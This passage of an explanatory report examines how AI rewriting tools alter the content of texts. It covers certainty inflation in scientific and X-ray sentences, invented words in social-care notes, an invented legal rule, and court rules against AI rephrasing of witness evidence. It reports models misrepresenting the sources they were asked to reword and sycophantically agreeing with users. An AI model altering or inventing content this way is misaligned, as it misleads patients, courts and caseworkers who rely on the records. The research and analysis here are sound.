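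This comparison helps gauge the size of the effect, but it isn't controlled. The journalists were writing whole stories, perhaps after reading the full paper or talking to the researchers, and hadn't been asked to rewrite individual sentences. The main tests also used only findings that people had rated as closely matching their news versions. If the figure for journalists comes from the same pairs, that selection may have removed some of their worst distortions. A fair test would give reporters and models the same findings and instructions, which no one has yet done.

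### Larger models, repeated rewrites and less randomness

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on two of the tasks. For news style, the distortion rate fell from 74.8 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8 percent with Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7 percent with Opus 4.7. Nearly all of that improvement came from a drop in inflated certainty, from 49.6 to 31.7 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a lower distortion rate (69.5 percent) than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it inflated certainty slightly more often.

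The Claude and Gemini models differ in version as well as size, so the effect of size is easiest to isolate within GPT-5.4, where it made no consistent difference. In news-style rewrites, nano inflated or deflated 44.3 percent of the findings, mini 39.5 percent and the full model 46.1 percent. The full model deflated about twice as many findings (31 percent) as it inflated (15.1 percent). On radiology paraphrases, however, it inflated 16.2 percent and deflated only about 3 percent. A user therefore can't assume that a model errs in the same direction on every kind of text. The experiments ran from March to May 2026 and don't cover models released since.

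In another experiment, each model paraphrased its own output up to five times, and the judge compared every version with the original. For science, most of the distortion appeared in the first rewrite, and then it leveled off. For radiology, it kept growing. Claude Haiku had inflated 20 percent of the sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five, while deflation stayed below 15 percent for every model except Llama. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that effusions "may be present" and finally that they "are present". Each change looks small, so an editor who compared each version only with the previous one might accept them all.

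Randomness in word choice doesn't explain the results either. The main tests let the models sample from the likelier words at each step, as chatbots usually do. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness) to zero makes outputs more repeatable, because the model always takes the most probable next token. In these tests, this method, called greedy decoding, increased distortion by 9 to 20 percent, and most of the additional shifts were toward greater certainty. The stronger wording is thus often the model's most probable choice.

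### Asking the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would reduce distortion, using only the science tasks. They added three instructions one at a time: to preserve the original's meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three in place, the average distortion rate fell by about a fifth for paraphrases (from 50.6 to 40.1 percent) and by about a third for news style (from 64.3 to 41.9 percent).

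The first two instructions reduced shifts in both directions but left the imbalance unchanged. Only the explicit request to preserve certainty brought inflation and deflation close to equal. For paraphrases, inflation fell from 26.7 to 19.4 percent, while deflation, calculated by subtracting inflation from the totals, fell only from about 24 to 21 percent.

A balanced set of errors can still be a large one. Suppose a similar instruction led a model to keep "probably" in the sentence about Mr A's tablets. Of the five rewrites, one would now sound more certain than its source and one less certain, so the ratio would be 1. But the record would still state an unconfirmed chest infection as fact and cast doubt on an anemia that the blood test had shown. A doctor can't offset one error against the other, because each could lead to a different wrong decision.

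Someone using thousands of rewritten findings to estimate how settled a field is would get a less skewed impression if the errors overstated and understated certainty equally often. For a person whose own record has changed, the distortion rate matters much more than the ratio of overstatements to understatements. Even with all three instructions, that rate stayed at about 40 percent on these tasks.

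### Other evidence from clinical text

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests models on clinical summaries and on versions written for patients. It checks whether each uncertain diagnosis appears in the new text and, for those that do, counts how often the model keeps the same level of uncertainty, removes the doubt entirely or adds more. "Possible pneumonia" can disappear, stay possible, turn into "pneumonia" or become "pneumonia cannot be excluded", and the clinical consequences differ in each case.

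The models kept the source's level of uncertainty less than half the time, and a more guarded prompt helped but didn't solve the problem. The two studies agree on the value of prompting. The losses look worse than in the X-ray sentences of Belem and colleagues, where at least 60 percent of rewrites showed no clear change, but the tasks were harder. A summary has to compress and reorganize its source, and the measure covers diagnoses that were already uncertain, whereas half of the X-ray sentences sounded certain. *Possible or Definite?* also ran every model at a temperature of zero to favor faithful output. Given the effect of greedy decoding on the science findings, that setting may have increased the losses.

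Ansari (2026), in *The Slop Paradox*, looked at requests closer to a change of format. Language models summarized 450 chest X-ray reports for electronic records, rewrote them in a standard style or prepared them as teaching cases. Ansari concludes that such rewriting erodes clinical uncertainty, based on how much hedging language was lost. That kind of measure is easy to apply, but it can understate or overstate the change in certainty. If a rewrite changes "could represent" to "strongly suggests", the claim sounds much surer but still contains a hedge. Dropping "possibly" from "could possibly represent" removes a hedge but hardly changes the meaning.

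Doctors' corrections also suggest that AI can make claims sound too certain. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts of consultation notes with the versions clinicians approved. Where clinicians replaced wording, they added hedges more often than they removed them, and their changes to hedging tended to make the notes less certain. The drafts may have claimed more than the consultations supported, or clinicians may have hedged to protect themselves, a use of hedging the paper also mentions. Because the drafts were new notes rather than rewrites, there is no source sentence to show which explanation is right in a given case.

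## What has happened in care, medical, police and court records?

A British social worker asked an AI tool to give a document a more "person-centred" tone and found that the tool had inserted words nobody had said. Person-centred writing in social care puts the person's own wishes and views first, so a later reader could easily mistake the inserted words for that person's own. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported the case in its 2026 study of AI transcription tools in social work.

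These tools can transcribe a conversation, condense the transcript into a note or assessment, and rewrite a finished document in another tone. Errors can occur at each stage, but each has a different standard. A transcript should match the recording, a summary may leave things out but should add nothing, and a change of tone should keep every claim and add none. Only errors made in changing the tone are content drift, and most of the errors reported in official records arose during transcription or summarizing.

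### Social care notes in Britain

The Institute's researchers interviewed people in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on adult social care law, counts 39 social workers and managers in total. But the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) counts 39 social workers who had used the tools, and mentions the senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools as a separate group. The researchers sorted the interviews by theme and drew five main findings.

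One social worker said an AI tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned it, according to the British Association of Social Workers article *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The tool made this error while transcribing or summarising a conversation, not while changing a document's tone. Another social worker often found "gibberish" in the transcripts, and others saw tools record irrelevant information.

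The social worker caught the false warning before it entered the case note. However, CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from a Christian campaigning charity, says that such warnings have appeared in official records in some cases. Unless that claim is based on other cases, it wrongly describes an error that was caught as one that entered the record.

Several social workers also complained that the tools' writing was "very academic and very formal" and "not as person-centred" as their own. This helps explain why someone would ask the AI to change the tone, and that second request can cause content drift even if the first draft was accurate.

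Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all the social workers said the tools brought meaningful improvements. Parker argues that the tools could free social workers to spend considerably more time with the people in their care. But the councils' own evaluations concentrated on efficiency rather than the effects on those people, so the councils have better evidence about the time saved than about the errors introduced. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

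Interviews can show that a failure occurs, but not how often. One of the 39 social workers reported a failure, but each had used the tools on an unknown number of documents, so the share of rewrites that go wrong is unknown. The interviewees could report only the errors they had noticed, so the problem may be more common than they thought. It may also be rarer than a striking story suggests. Estimating the rate would require comparing a sample of rewrites with their sources, statement by statement. Many records are at stake. CARE reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care and that 98 percent of general practitioners have access to it through one digital platform.

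### Medical records

*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language and Format* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 rewrote 50 discharge summaries from a New York hospital system for patients. Hospitals write these documents when a patient goes home. Two physicians reviewed each new version. The average reading level fell from eleventh grade to sixth grade, which met patients' need for easier text.

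The results for content were weaker. Physicians gave the top score for accuracy in only 54 of the 100 reviews and judged the version entirely complete in 56. They raised safety concerns in 18, mostly about omissions, although they also found several false statements. Because each version had two reviewers, those 18 reviews could concern as few as nine patients. The model also reorganized the summaries, so some of the omissions may come from condensing rather than from plainer wording. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do better.

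A version rewritten for patients can also keep every statement but mislead them about how sure the doctors are. This happened with some of the X-ray sentences in the study by Belem and colleagues.

AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, raise a related problem. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* reports three researchers' argument that a scribe behaves more like another clinician in the room than like a stenographer, because it selects material and brings in assumptions. The researchers point out that patients also convey emotions, uncertainty and their own explanations of an illness. If a patient says, "I suppose it's the stress," a note in clinical language might leave that out or list stress as the cause. The researchers do not measure how often scribes make such changes, and the errors they describe arise in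 drafting, before anyone asks for a different tone.

### Police reports

American police forces have used AI mainly to draft reports, not to restyle them. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative, which the officer then edits.

In December 2025, Fox 13, a television station in Salt Lake City, reported on a trial of AI report-writing software by police in Heber City, Utah. One draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background, and treated it as part of the incident. This was a failure of summary. The error was obvious in this case, but a threat spoken by a film character could be mistaken for evidence.

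Utah and California passed laws on AI-assisted police reports in 2025. Utah's Senate Bill 180 requires a report with AI-generated content to carry a disclaimer and its author to certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524 requires a similar disclosure and the officer's signature. Police there must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had complained earlier that year that Draft One did not save its drafts, so nobody could tell the officer's words from the software's.

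Neither law forbids officers from using AI to reword a report. California's duty to disclose would probably cover an officer who asks a chatbot to make a finished narrative sound more professional. The duty to keep the AI's draft would help less in that case, because a defense lawyer would need the officer's original version to find content drift.

### Court rules on rewording a witness

Some courts have gone further and restricted rewording. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), a practice note in force since February 2025, prohibits using generative AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing a witness's evidence". An affidavit, witness statement or character reference must also state that AI did not generate its content, including by rephrasing. Lawyers may still use AI to prepare chronologies,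 summarize documents and draft legal arguments if they check every citation themselves.

The court's list closely matches the kinds of content drift. Embellishing adds claims or judgments, while strengthening and diluting distort certainty by raising or lowering it. The court's ban on "otherwise rephrasing" also covers changes that leave the meaning intact.

Other courts in the state have adopted the rule. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) applied it from January 2026, and UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) lists the District Court and the Land and Environment Court among the others. The Supreme Court was reviewing the note in March 2026, and the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed it in May.

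The practice note exempts software that "merely corrects spelling or grammar" and does not generate substantive content. This exemption is workable for an ordinary spelling checker but less clear for a chatbot, which can correct a comma or rewrite a paragraph. Claude Haiku's grammar edit of the essay on self-driving cars, for instance, reversed one of the student's reasons. A witness who asks for a grammar check may not know whether the exemption covers the result until someone compares the two versions.

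In England and Wales, witnesses must give written evidence in their own words where practicable. The Business and Property Courts set stricter rules for trial statements in Practice Direction 57AC. A lawyer may draft the statement, but its content must not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness said.

The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil procedure, proposed that lawyers who help prepare trial witness statements declare that AI did not generate the content. Its list of prohibited changes is almost the same as the one from New South Wales. The report is unclear about grammar correction. It lists this among the "administrative uses" that need no declaration, but also remarks that a lawyer who uses AI to improve a witness's grammar would appear to go beyond what the practice direction permits.

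The two professional bodies supported a declaration. The law firm CMS reports that the Bar Council, which represents barristers, said many AI tools enhance text or suggest changes, so a statement might contain conclusions the witness would not have reached. Others were less sure that new rules were necessary. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reports that the working group reviewing the responses found "different views" among them and recognized that existing principles on preparing and testing evidence already covered many of the concerns.

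The Civil Justice Council's final report, published in October 2026, recommends that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), the working group said it was concerned with the result of using AI, not the use itself. The declaration is still a recommendation, but the Council has asked the committee responsible for the civil procedure rules to write a practice direction, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

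A test based on results is fairer to someone who used AI harmlessly, but it is harder to apply. The interim proposal would have ruled out the declaration after any AI rephrasing, while the final one requires somebody to decide whether the rephrasing influenced the substance. A witness who sees "often" where the draft had "sometimes" may not think the substance has changed. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* also reports a broader concern among lawyers that even routine preparation and research could count as influence.

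### A witness statement edited with ChatGPT

An English case from 2026, Godwin v Godwin, shows what can happen when a witness can't prove that an AI edit was harmless. Two brothers, neither of whom had a lawyer, disagreed about how to lay their father's body to rest. The defendant brother and his former wife said in their witness statements that a "digital assistant", by which they meant ChatGPT, had given them limited help with grammar, spelling and "presentation".

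Both witnesses said that they had written the first drafts themselves and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* quotes the judge's reasons for doubting whether the statements were in their own words. He did not have the first drafts. He also found "digital assistant" an odd name for an AI tool, and could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase or that the defendant had chosen it to obscure the use of AI. He therefore treated both witnesses' evidence with caution.

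Nobody showed that ChatGPT had altered any facts, so the case is weak evidence about how models edit. It is good evidence that an undocumented edit can harm a witness. If the two had kept and produced their drafts, the judge could have checked their account in a few minutes.

### Why a court may forbid even rephrasing

A witness's choice of words is part of the evidence. If a witness says "I think he pushed her" instead of "He pushed her", the judge can infer that the witness may not have seen it clearly. A model that removes "I think" to tidy the sentence removes something the other side's lawyer would want to ask about. Most models tend to inflate certainty, which could make witnesses seem surer than they are, although Belem and colleagues tested scientific and medical sentences, not testimony.

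Rephrasing a statement can also change what the witness remembers. According to the law firm Dechert, Practice Direction 57AC tells lawyers to avoid, as far as possible, any practice that might alter or influence a witness's recollection. A witness who reads a polished version several times before a trial may come to remember the event as that version describes it. Cross-examination is poor at exposing this, because the witness would be honestly reporting an altered memory.

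New material could also enter the case without anyone vouching for it. The Law Society of New South Wales's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice* reports that the society's president described this as "contamination of witness statements with material not properly in evidence". The clearest example is an invented quotation, such as a neighbor's shout of "Get out".

These arguments don't apply in the same way to legal submissions, because a judge can assess a submission on its merits regardless of who worded it. The Lady Chief Justice told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers more helpful and easier to digest. The Civil Justice Council saw no need for lawyers to declare AI use in their own arguments.

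The strictest version of the rule has drawbacks, however. Doughty Street Chambers sets out the view that AI could help people with learning difficulties or little education give their evidence more clearly. Word processors already suggest phrasing, and lawyers have long helped clients word their statements. In the same article, the chambers doubts that technology or human judgment can reliably detect AI use in a document. A ban therefore depends heavily on honest declarations, and it may burden careful witnesses more than dishonest ones.

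The Council's treatment of translation suggests that rewording matters most when nobody can check it. The Council was willing to consider machine translation of witness statements, even though translation replaces every word the witness used, partly because the original should be available for comparison. But it warned that AI-prepared statements could mislead unless lawyers were required to keep notes or recordings of the interview.

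A 2026 criminal appeal supports the same conclusion, although it concerned coaching rather than rewriting. The sole prosecution witness in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, and the material on the witness's phone included likely questions with suggested answers. The trial judge stopped the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision because the witness had recorded a video interview long before using AI and the jury could see the AI material for itself. The interview gave the jury an account that the AI could not have influenced, which the judge in Godwin v Godwin did not have. The Court of Appeal still said that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare.

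### How an error survives, and who answers for it

Once an error is in a record, each person who relies on it can make it look better supported. *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith* (Mullen, 2026), a judgment of the High Court in London, traces one error through the law firm Pinsent Masons. The error began in legal research rather than a rewrite, but the messages and drafts show how it passed from one reader to the next.

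The judge had asked the firm what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program, which invented the text of an insolvency rule. The program warned that it was not fully confident of the exact wording and advised checking it on the government's legislation website. The solicitor emailed the invented text to a senior associate without including the warning or saying that the text came from AI.

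The senior associate found the text plausible and did not look up the rule. The program then drafted a letter to the court, and the partner in charge took the quotation at face value and approved the letter. The senior associate gave it only a cursory review because the partner had already read it. The program's earlier output had included an instruction to verify the wording, but the letter sent to the court presented it as an "express power". The judge looked up the rule and found that it contained nothing of the sort. A second letter, also prepared with AI, described the quotation as a summary, an explanation the judge found impossible to accept.

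Care and medical records also pass from one reader to another. Suppose the rewritten note about Mr A says that his "devoted daughter" visits on Sundays. An assessor might record strong family support, and a manager who sees only the assessment might then decide that he needs fewer visits from carers. Neither would have a reason to question the word "devoted", and the assessment would seem to confirm the note. The Durham article makes a similar point about AI scribes, whose accounts stay in a patient's record and influence later treatment.

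The judge in Cork v Smith could check the quotation against the official text of the rule, but there may be no equivalent record of what Mr A said in his kitchen. If nobody kept a recording or the original notes, the rewritten version, including any words the model made up, becomes the best surviving evidence of the conversation.

In most of these settings, the person who signs or submits the document is responsible for it. California requires the police officer's signature, and English lawyers are responsible for what they submit to a court even if a program drafted it. Pinsent Masons referred itself to the solicitors' regulator and agreed to pay its former clients' costs arising from the judge's question. Social work staff "assume full responsibility" for the tools but differ significantly on how reliable the tools are and what human oversight involves, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's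 report, as quoted by the Probation Institute. BASW warns that social workers could face legal action over the errors.

This arrangement gives the signer a strong reason to check the text, but the signer doesn't always have a reliable source to check it against. An officer can replay the camera footage, and a solicitor can look up a rule. But a social worker who approves a reworded note weeks after a visit, without a recording or the first draft, can check it only against memory.

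## Why does a request about tone produce new claims, judgments and quotations?

The social worker who wanted a more person-centred document asked only for a change of tone, but the AI added new words. Researchers have not traced additions like that to a single cause. Experiments on rewriting show that the wording of a request affects drift, and that asking for a particular register, such as news style, increases it. The evidence that preference training contributes comes mostly from other tasks, such as answering questions. One experiment looked for signs that models write their own beliefs into the text and found almost none. All of these explanations also depend on how a model edits, since its method allows it to change every sentence.

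### The model writes every sentence again

A human editor who dislikes one word can cross it out and leave the rest alone. A chatbot usually generates the whole text again, so it has to reproduce even the sentences that needed no change. Suppose that each sentence has a probability p of coming back with a different meaning, and that errors in different sentences are independent. For a text of n sentences, the probability of at least one change is:

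P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 percent, a 20-sentence care note has a 33 percent chance of at least one change, and a 50-sentence report has a 64 percent chance. If the model had rewritten only three of the 20 sentences in the care note, the chance would be 6 percent.

These rates are invented but plausible. Belem and colleagues found changes in certainty in 2 to 5 percent of sentences in whole X-ray reports. At those rates, the formula gives a six-sentence report an 11 to 26 percent chance of at least one such change.

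Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misreads the situation at the start can repeat the mistake throughout the text. At 2 percent per sentence, a 20-sentence note averages 0.4 changed sentences. If the changes came in groups of four, only one note in ten would contain any, but that note would have at least four changed sentences.

The source text also matters, since a model can only remove hedges that the text contains. Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words in the X-ray sentences and 1.54 in the scientific findings. They suggest this difference is one reason repeated paraphrasing kept inflating the X-ray sentences after the scientific findings had leveled off, but they did not test the idea.

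Rewriting the whole text explains how content can change, but not why the changes follow a pattern. Models can copy text, and one that was asked only to proofread in the *CrisisFake* study returned many posts untouched. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models from three companies moved student essays in the same direction, whereas random slips should move them in all directions. Most models also raise certainty more often than they lower it, and they did so even more when Belem and colleagues removed the randomness from word choice.

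Chance may still play a part in other kinds of drift. Belem and colleagues note that in earlier studies, less randomness helped models preserve information. Researchers could directly test whether regenerating the text causes drift by having a model make the same change of tone in two ways, once by rewriting the page and once by listing individual words to replace. If both methods altered equally many claims, regenerating the text would not be an important cause.

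### Registers bring their usual content with them

Texts in the same register tend to share content as well as tone. Science news often describes researchers discovering things, and person-centred care notes often include wishes, feelings and direct speech. A language model learns to predict the next word from texts like these, which don't mark which words are style and which report a fact about one person. When a user asks for a register, the model therefore becomes more likely to produce its usual content too.

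Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model's training text included 1,000 clinical notes and 1,000 person-centred notes, with the following content:

| Content | Clinical notes that contain it | Person-centred notes that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from the person | 50 | 600 |
| A wish or feeling | 100 | 900 |
| Praise for a relative | 20 | 300 |

Suppose the model is rewriting a note that contains none of these, and for each kind of content it follows the source 90 percent of the time and otherwise writes whatever is typical of the register. The probability of an invented quotation is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent, in the clinical register and 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent, in the person-centred one. The change of tone makes an invented quotation 12 times as likely, even though the model follows the source equally often in both registers. A team that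 rewrote 500 notes could expect about 30 invented quotations in the person-centred register, compared with two or three in the clinical one.

This would explain the invented quotation in the note about Mr A. After a person-centred note mentions missed lunches and a visiting daughter, a remark from Mr A is likely to follow. Once the model has produced an opening quotation mark, the most probable next words are something a person in his position might say, such as "I don't like to be a bother." The model generates those words the same way it generates the rest of the note, without checking whether anyone said them. "Devoted" could appear in the same way, since it is a common adjective for a daughter who visits every week.

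Belem and colleagues found more distortion when they asked for news style than when they asked for a plain paraphrase, which is the best evidence that register matters. Some models also adopted stock openings from science journalism, such as "Researchers have". News style still inflated certainty more after the researchers controlled for changes in length, the similarity of the two texts and differences between the models.

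So asking for a register can cause drift. The models' training text may explain why, but that is still an inference, since the experiment didn't examine or change that text. Belem and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and point out that training could also reduce drift. Radiologists have established conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, and a model that had learned them might keep more of the hedges in an X-ray report.

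Human journalists changed the certainty of the findings much less often than the models did, so the models did not simply reproduce the average habits of science news. They may instead exaggerate whatever is common. If 60 percent of person-centred notes contained a quotation, for example, a model that always chose the more probable option would put one in every note. That would fit the increase in distortion when the researchers removed randomness, though they did not test this explanation.

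The register also can't explain everything, because models distorted many of the findings when asked only to paraphrase them. The evidence is also about certainty, not quotations. Researchers could test the explanation on quotations by asking for the same note in several registers and counting what each version added. Invented speech should be common in person-centred notes and feature articles and rare in technical summaries. If it were equally common in all three, the explanation would be wrong.

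### Raters may reward the livelier version

Developers train models on people's choices between responses, and a rater comparing two versions of the note about Mr A might well prefer the one with the devoted daughter. Suppose that raters notice an invented detail with probability d, and that they always reject the version containing it when they do. When they miss the detail, they choose the livelier version with probability q. The version with the invention then wins this share of the comparisons:

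(1 − d) × q

If raters notice 30 percent of inventions and otherwise prefer the livelier text 80 percent of the time, the invented version wins 56 percent of the comparisons, and training pushes the model toward invention. To reverse that, raters would have to notice more than 37.5 percent of the inventions. This can happen even if no rater wants false details, because false details often come with livelier writing and checking is tedious.

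There is evidence that raters favor confident wording, but it comes from question answering. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that Belem and colleagues cite, compared models at different stages of training. It found that a preference for words that strengthen certainty emerged after training on human feedback, and that both reward models and human raters penalized expressions of uncertainty.

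The results for rewriting are less consistent. Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it, and the full GPT-5.4 did the same when rewriting findings in news style. Developers usually train chat models like these on preferences. If that training rewarded confidence everywhere, both models should have raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

Warmth is closer to what users ask for when they want a change of tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations between people and chatbots. They rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the rewritten replies. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common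 misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models got 4 to 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest increase (8.6 points) on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, higher than any of the four task averages for plain questions. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed for most of the models, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

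Warmth itself, rather than the extra training, seems to be responsible for the added errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The condition most like a user's request for a warmer text was telling those two models to be warm, without new training. This also increased errors, though by smaller and less consistent amounts.

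However, the study doesn't show that preference training causes content drift. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on example replies, not on raters' choices, so their result fits the idea that a warm tone brings its own content, such as agreement and reassurance, at least as well as the idea that raters reward warmth. The models may also have learned errors from warm training replies whose content had drifted when they were rewritten. The tests also required the models to answer from what they had learned in training, whereas a model rewriting a care note is given the facts.

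The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. When editing, a sycophantic model should side with the writer, so sycophancy might explain rewrites that overstate the writer's case. It doesn't explain the rewrites in the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues that contradicted the writer's position.

If raters prefer longer responses, training on their ratings could lead models to add claims in a similar way. A rewrite that already contains everything in the source can grow only through wordier phrasing or new material. But length doesn't explain inflated certainty well, because Belem and colleagues found more inflation in shorter rewrites. It also doesn't explain the errors of the warm models, whose replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models.

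The most useful experiment would compare how one model rewrites the same source texts before and after preference training. If the content drifted equally in both cases, raters' preferences could not be the cause. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison for question answering, but Belem and colleagues list preference training only as a hypothesis for why drift occurs in rewriting, because existing studies did not examine it.

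### A request to improve a text can mean several things

When Abdulhai and colleagues let people write essays with a chatbot, some asked it to review what they had written, while others asked it to expand their ideas, finish a draft or write the whole essay. Given this range of requests, "make this better" could mean smoother sentences or a stronger argument, so strengthening the argument is not obviously a misreading.

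OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models that are transforming a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, to change nothing that the user didn't ask to have changed. In one example, a programmer wants type labels added to code that contains a bug. The model should leave the bug alone. It should point the bug out in a chat, but make no comment if the output will go straight into another program. Under this rule, a model editing the note about Mr A could remark that "sometimes" is vague, but could not replace it with "often".

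Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) discusses a case even closer to a request about tone, in which a user wants help with the flow of an essay. It says the user "likely doesn't want radical changes", and that a model that makes substantive edits to the content has interpreted the request "too liberally". Both companies' rules therefore treat content drift as a mistake when the user has asked only about style.

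A vaguer request leaves more to the model's judgment. OpenAI wants a model that is unsure of the user's intent to make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate, but to avoid trivial questions. Anthropic wants its model to ask only when a request is genuinely ambiguous. A model told only to "improve" a text will often have to guess what the user wants, and a user who doesn't compare the rewrite with the original won't find out what it guessed.

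OpenAI's rules also encourage invention in some writing tasks. In one example about creativity, a user asks for a tweet announcing 40 percent off all baked goods for Mother's Day. OpenAI marks "40% off on baked goods this Mother's Day!" as a violation because it only repeats what the user provided. One of the approved suggestions advertises cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes, none of which the user mentioned. This is harmless for a baker, who knows what the shop sells. But a request to make a dull notice more engaging falls between transforming a text and writing a new one, where the two rules conflict.

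The published rules are also aims that models may not fully meet. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a target and says OpenAI does not claim that its models already behave this way perfectly. The wording described here dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce an update in August 2026 but do not list the rule on transforming text among the changes.

Experiments confirm that the wording of the request matters. Models changed student essays much more when told to rewrite them than when told to revise them for grammar. In the science tasks, instructions to preserve meaning and certainty reduced distortion.

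A clearer request is worth making, but ambiguity can't explain all of the drift. Even with those instructions, about 40 percent of the rewrites differed from the source in certainty, and the judge's errors are unlikely to account for that many. The models that reversed the position of tweets also had a standing instruction to keep the user's meaning.

### Beliefs explain little of the change in certainty

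A model might strengthen claims that its training supports and weaken those that its training contradicts. A human expert editing a colleague's paper could do the same without noticing. Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings. They asked models for their own view of each finding, then combined the position and its certainty into a score for how strongly the model supported or opposed the finding. They compared these scores with the direction and size of the changes in the rewrites.

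They measured the relationship with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which compares the findings two at a time. A pair fits the hypothesis if the finding that the model supports more strongly is also the one whose certainty rose more. If F pairs fit the hypothesis and C pairs contradict it, then, leaving ties aside:

τ = (F − C) / (F + C)

A value of 1 would mean that every pair fits the hypothesis, and 0 would mean that belief does not help predict the change. The result was about −0.1. If there were no ties, 45 of every 100 pairs would fit the hypothesis and 55 would contradict it, so the relationship was very weak and in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

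This is good evidence that belief is not the main cause of certainty distortion in science, but a model's stated view may differ from whatever influences its rewriting. Also, if the models supported nearly all of the findings, the statistic would have had little variation to detect.

The test didn't cover stance shifts, where a leaning from training is a more plausible cause. The one-sided flips in tweets about feminism could reflect a political position learned in training, although Gemma 3 12B's shifts toward both Trump and Clinton count against that. Researchers could ask each model for its position on each topic and check whether the answers predict the direction of the flips.

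Belief is an even less likely explanation for changes to records about individuals. A model may have been trained on text about a scientific finding, but it has no information about whether Mr A's daughter is devoted. The models still changed the certainty of many sentences about individual patients' X-rays.

Belem and colleagues suggest that familiarity could affect a rewrite even where belief does not. A model trained on many versions of a scientific claim may fall back on the usual wording and lose the hedge in the source, while an observation about one patient has no usual wording. This would fit the lower distortion rates for X-ray sentences, although the different instructions could also explain those rates. Comparing rewrites of findings published before and after a model's training cutoff would help separate the two explanations. If familiar wording is the cause, rewrites of the newer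 findings should keep more of the hedges.

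## Do writers notice the changes, and do they mind?

In the largest study of this question, most writers accepted an AI version of their opinion with few or no edits, even though these versions tended to make the writers seem more extreme, which most of them said they did not want. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 2,939 writers in the UK and separate groups of readers, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. The readers rated paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI might be involved. The study therefore measures how a text comes across, which is related to content drift but not the same. A paragraph could seem more extreme because the model dropped a "perhaps", or only because the sentences were smoother.

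In the main experiment, in the summer of 2025, 1,501 writers each gave their views on three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a new paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's full paragraph. The writers edited this paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

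About ten readers rated each paragraph on 29 dimensions, including the writer's apparent confidence, mood and income. The main analysis kept the writers' edits and excluded the 15.7 percent of cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, so it covers text that people might have sent.

### How the writers came across

For the 20 dimensions scored from 0 to 100, the researchers report an average marginal effect. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings, used it to predict each rating with and without AI assistance, and averaged the differences:

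AME = (1/N) Σ (predicted rating with AI − predicted rating without AI)

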